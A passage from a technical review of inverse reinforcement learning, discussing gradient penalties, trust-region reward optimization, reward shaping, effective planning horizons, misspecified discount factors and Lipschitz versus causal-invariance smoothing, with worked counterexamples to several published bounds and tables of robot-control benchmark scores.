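Blondé and colleagues call the penalty necessary, but that claim applies to their own algorithm and computing budget. Orsini and colleagues later trained more than 500,000 agents and found that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often did as well. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge this result but reply that these methods also limit the slope, though indirectly.

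The penalty generally worked better at points sampled on the lines between the agent's moves and the expert's than at points scattered around either. Blondé and colleagues suggest that the reward then rises gradually as the agent approaches the expert's behaviour, guiding it much as a widened target guides an agent that would otherwise receive no reward.

### From a smooth reward to smooth values

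A smooth reward doesn't guarantee smooth Q-values, because small differences between states can grow over time. Blondé and colleagues derive a limit for deterministic environments and policies. Let δ be the largest slope of the reward, A the largest change in the next state per unit of change in the present state and action, and B the largest change in the agent's action per unit of change in the state. According to their result, the slope of Q is at most

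δ / √(1 − γ²C), where C = A² · max(1, B²)

provided that γ²C is below 1.

The printed limit is too low. Suppose the state never changes, the reward equals the state, and the agent always takes the same action. Then A = 1, B = 0 and δ = 1. With γ = 0.9, raising the state by 1 raises the return by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the formula allows at most 2.3. The proof goes wrong where it assumes that the square of a sum is never more than the sum of the squares. A safe version is

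δ / (1 − γA√(1 + B²))

which requires γA√(1 + B²) to be below 1. It gives exactly 10 in this example.

The condition is hard to meet. With γ = 0.9 and A = 1, a policy with B = 0.3 can make Q about 17 times as steep as the reward, and with B = 1 there is no limit on how steep Q can be. When a robot is about to fall, small differences in posture grow at every step, so A can easily exceed 1. The evidence for the gradient penalty therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

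The penalty acts on D, but the agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which has slope |∇D|/(1 − D). If |∇D| is near k, this slope is close to k early in training, when D is near 0 for the agent's moves, and reaches 2k when D is ½. The reward log D instead has slope |∇D|/D, which can be very large when D is near 0. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this explains their poor results with log D.

### Limiting each change to the reward

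A gradient penalty limits how much the reward differs between neighbouring states. A program can also limit how much the reward changes between rounds, which would have prevented the oscillation between A and B. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for programs that maximise ℓ, the average log-probability that the learned policy gives to the expert's actions. The rule for w changes it in the direction that increases ℓ, but with α = 1 the step is too large and passes the maximum.

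Their theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), aims to ensure that ℓ never falls. Computing ℓ for a new reward requires training a new policy. TRRO therefore uses a substitute, L, which compares how well the expert and the old policy would do under the new reward. At the old reward, L has the same value and slope as ℓ. If ε is the largest change in the reward for any state and action, then

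ℓ(new) ≥ L(new) − Cε

The constant C depends on the number of actions, the size of the rewards and γ. The program picks the reward that maximizes the right-hand side, trains the policy fully, and repeats. This maximum is at least ℓ(old), because the program can always keep the old reward, so ℓ can't fall.

However, the penalty is so large that the program never changes the reward. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, C is about 111,000. A change of size ε can raise L by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 20ε, so keeping the old reward always scores best. The same holds for any number of actions and any γ, so the guarantee is true only because the reward stays the same. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the old reward may be a local maximum, in which case the program needs a wider search, but they do not pursue this. They modelled TRRO on trust region policy optimization,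 a reinforcement learning method that avoids the problem because its penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the change. For a small enough step, the gain is then larger than the penalty.

The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable weight. It raises the weight when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and lowers it when the reward has changed by much less. This lets PIRO learn, but the guarantee no longer applies.

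The closest comparison is ML-IRL, which maximises the same ℓ using ordinary gradient steps without such a penalty. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Task | Expert | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
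| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO had the highest average score on eight of the nine tasks, and GAIL did better on Hopper. Average scores don't measure stability. Chen and colleagues judged it from the learning curves and found PIRO steadier than the other methods overall, although it fluctuated in the mazes. They add that training still depends on a stable method for learning the policy, and that PIRO needs fresh experience from the current policy, which may take substantial resources to collect.

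A steadily rising ℓ also does not show which of the equally good rewards the program has found, because every shaped version of a reward has the same ℓ.

### Shaping inside the learning loop

Some IRL methods use this freedom to add a shaping term. The term can make the agent's learning problem easier, change the reward that the program infers, or both.

AIRL includes a shaping term, γh(s') − h(s), but the proof that it recovers the reward requires deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, the term depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent that steps right from cell 3 of the corridor reaches cell 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips back to cell 2. With γ = 0.9 and h equal to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 2, 3 and 4, the term is 0 after a success and −0.171 after a slip, even though the agent chose the same action.

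*Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces h(s') with its average over the possible next states, as predicted by a learned model of the environment. In the corridor, the term is then about −0.034 for every step right from cell 3. With a correct model, averaging leaves the expected reward for each action unchanged, so the optimal policies stay the same. If the model wrongly predicted a 50% chance of a slip, the term would be about −0.086, which would unduly lower the reward for stepping right. Zhan and colleagues derive limits on the harm that such errors can do.

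This method changes the form of the inferred reward through the averaged term, and it speeds up learning because the model also generates imagined episodes for the agent to practise on. On simulated robots, Zhan and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods in random environments and is competitive in deterministic ones, while needing less experience. Anyone who reuses the reward elsewhere has to recompute or remove the averaged term, as with the shaped table that failed when the controls were swapped.

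Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, use shaping only to make the agent's problem easier. An IRL program may have to solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round, so a reward that needs less planning ahead could save a lot of computation. They propose the potential

Φ(s) = ½ [max Q_random(s, a) + V*(s)]

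where Q_random is the value of an action if the agent behaves randomly afterwards. The inferred reward changes only by a potential-based term.

They tested this in a 5 × 5 grid with 500 runs of a deep Q-network. The network learned faster with the shaped reward than with the original one. It got stuck before reaching the goal when trained with a third reward, which a standard IRL method had inferred from the optimal policy. All three rewards had the same optimal policy, so an IRL program can infer a reward that explains the expert's behavior perfectly but is still very hard to learn from.

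The experiment used exact values for V*, which requires having already solved the task, and Cooke and colleagues don't claim to have reduced the computation IRL needs. Their derivation of Φ is also flawed, because it minimises the logarithm of a product that the chosen potential makes zero or negative in every state, where the logarithm is undefined. The experiment is therefore the only evidence for this potential.

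### Learning from few demonstrations

With few demonstrations, an IRL program can overfit to chance features of the sample. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that planning less far ahead than the expert can reduce this overfitting. Their "effective horizon" is the horizon the learner uses, and is unrelated to the measure of task difficulty of the same name.

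Suppose the expert has discount factor γ₀, the learner uses a smaller γ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With N observed choices, the learned policy falls short of the expert's by at most

2/(1 − γ)² · √[ln(|S| · |Π| / 2p) / 2N] + [1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ)]

with probability at least 1 − p. Here |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of different policies that could be optimal at the learner's discount factor. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows as the learner looks further ahead. The second is the cost of being more short-sighted than the expert.

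Five states with two actions each allow at most 32 deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in a given state. With p = 0.05 and γ₀ = 0.9, the bound is lowest at γ ≈ 0.23 for 100 observations, at γ ≈ 0.76 for 1,000, and at the expert's own 0.9 for 10,000. The bound is very loose, so these values indicate only the direction of the effect. With 1,000 observations, it still allows a loss of 7.9 out of a possible 10, even though the theorem assumes a deterministic expert and one observation in each of the five states would reveal that expert's whole policy.

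Xu and colleagues explain the trade-off by arguing that |Π| grows with γ. Whether it does depends on which rewards the learner considers. If any action may have the highest immediate reward, each of the 32 policies is optimal for some reward at every γ, so |Π| doesn't grow. The trade-off still holds in that case because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Xu and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on demonstrations that the program hasn't learned from. They added this step to two standard IRL algorithms, and the results on four tasks supported their analysis.

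The theorem is relevant to data stability, but it measures the performance of the learned policy rather than the distance between rewards, for which the outlook is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any model of behaviour where a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, two almost identical policies can come from rewards as far apart as their distance measure allows.

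When an expert's preferences are weak, opposite rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. With λ = 0.1, an agent that receives 0.001 more for A than for B picks A 50.25% of the time. If the preference is reversed, it picks A 49.75% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart, and an optimal agent trained on the wrong one would pick the worse action every time. This mistake is less likely when the expert has strong preferences, because opposite rewards then produce clearly different behaviour.

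### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate also examine errors in the discount factor that the observer assumes. In any environment where actions matter, however small the error, some reward that fits the behaviour is at least about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same is true of errors in the assumed transition probabilities. These results cover the models of behaviour that current IRL algorithms use.

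The leftover term from shaping with the wrong discount factor explains why. Suppose the expert in the corridor has a discount factor of 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer may infer the task reward plus 0.91Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is 20 in cells 0 to 4 and 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.91, this reward explains the expert's walk. With the expert's actual factor of 0.9, it leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per step for staying in the corridor. Wandering forever from cell 4 is worth 2, compared with 1 for finishing. A larger Φ would make the error worse, and the expert's behaviour doesn't limit how large Φ can be.

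This is a worst case, and an algorithm that prefers small rewards would be less likely to choose a potential of 20. It doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, who deliberately use the wrong discount factor, because they train the final policy with the same γ they used to infer the reward. In the corridor, an agent trained on the inferred reward walks to the goal with a discount factor of 0.91 but wanders with 0.9. An inferred reward is therefore safest when kept with the discount factor and environment model used to infer it.

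### When smoothing erases structure

In some tasks, the true reward changes sharply. Suppose an expert must step either onto a bridge, with a reward of 0, or into the lava beside it, with a reward of −1, and either step ends the episode. With λ = 0.1, the expert picks the lava about once in 22,000 choices. If a Lipschitz limit allows the rewards of the two neighbouring cells to differ by at most 0.25, an agent with the inferred reward and the same λ picks the lava about once in 13 choices.

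In this example, an agent that always takes the best action would still choose the bridge, because the limit shrinks the difference without reversing it. But in a larger map, other rewards may already vary slowly enough that the limit doesn't shrink them. The agent might then cross lava, whose penalty has shrunk to 0.25, to avoid a detour with a penalty of 0.5, even though the detour was well worth taking under the original rewards.

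Blondé and colleagues tested the extreme case of k = 0, where the gradient penalty pushes the discriminator towards giving every move the same score. Agents performed poorly unless the penalty had a very small weight.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) reports a milder loss. The experiment used five groups of 50 demonstrations in a grid world, where experts took different routes to a goal on the right. Without a penalty, the inferred reward followed the particular routes too closely. A Lipschitz penalty made the reward simpler but removed the increase from left to right that indicated the experts' shared goal. The researchers judged this from pictures of the rewards and reported no numerical measure.

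Their alternative is a causal invariance penalty. The program keeps the experts' demonstrations separate and discourages reward features that explain some experts better than others. In the grid, the resulting reward still rose towards the goal. This is a form of data stability, since the aim is a reward that depends less on which expert supplied the demonstrations.

Smoothing did much better on simulated robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues inferred rewards with AIRL, changed the robots' body masses, and trained new agents from scratch on the inferred rewards. The table shows scores under the task reward, averaged over five seeds.

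| Robot | No penalty | Lipschitz penalty | Causal invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The Lipschitz penalty raised the average score for four robots, from near zero in two cases, and lowered it sharply for Humanoid. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 1,600 for Humanoid both with and without the penalty. The comparison also favours causal invariance, because the researchers tried four non-zero strengths for that penalty and only two for the Lipschitz penalty. They chose the strengths for each robot separately, using the task reward. Someone who has only demonstrations can't use that reward to decide how much smoothing is too much.
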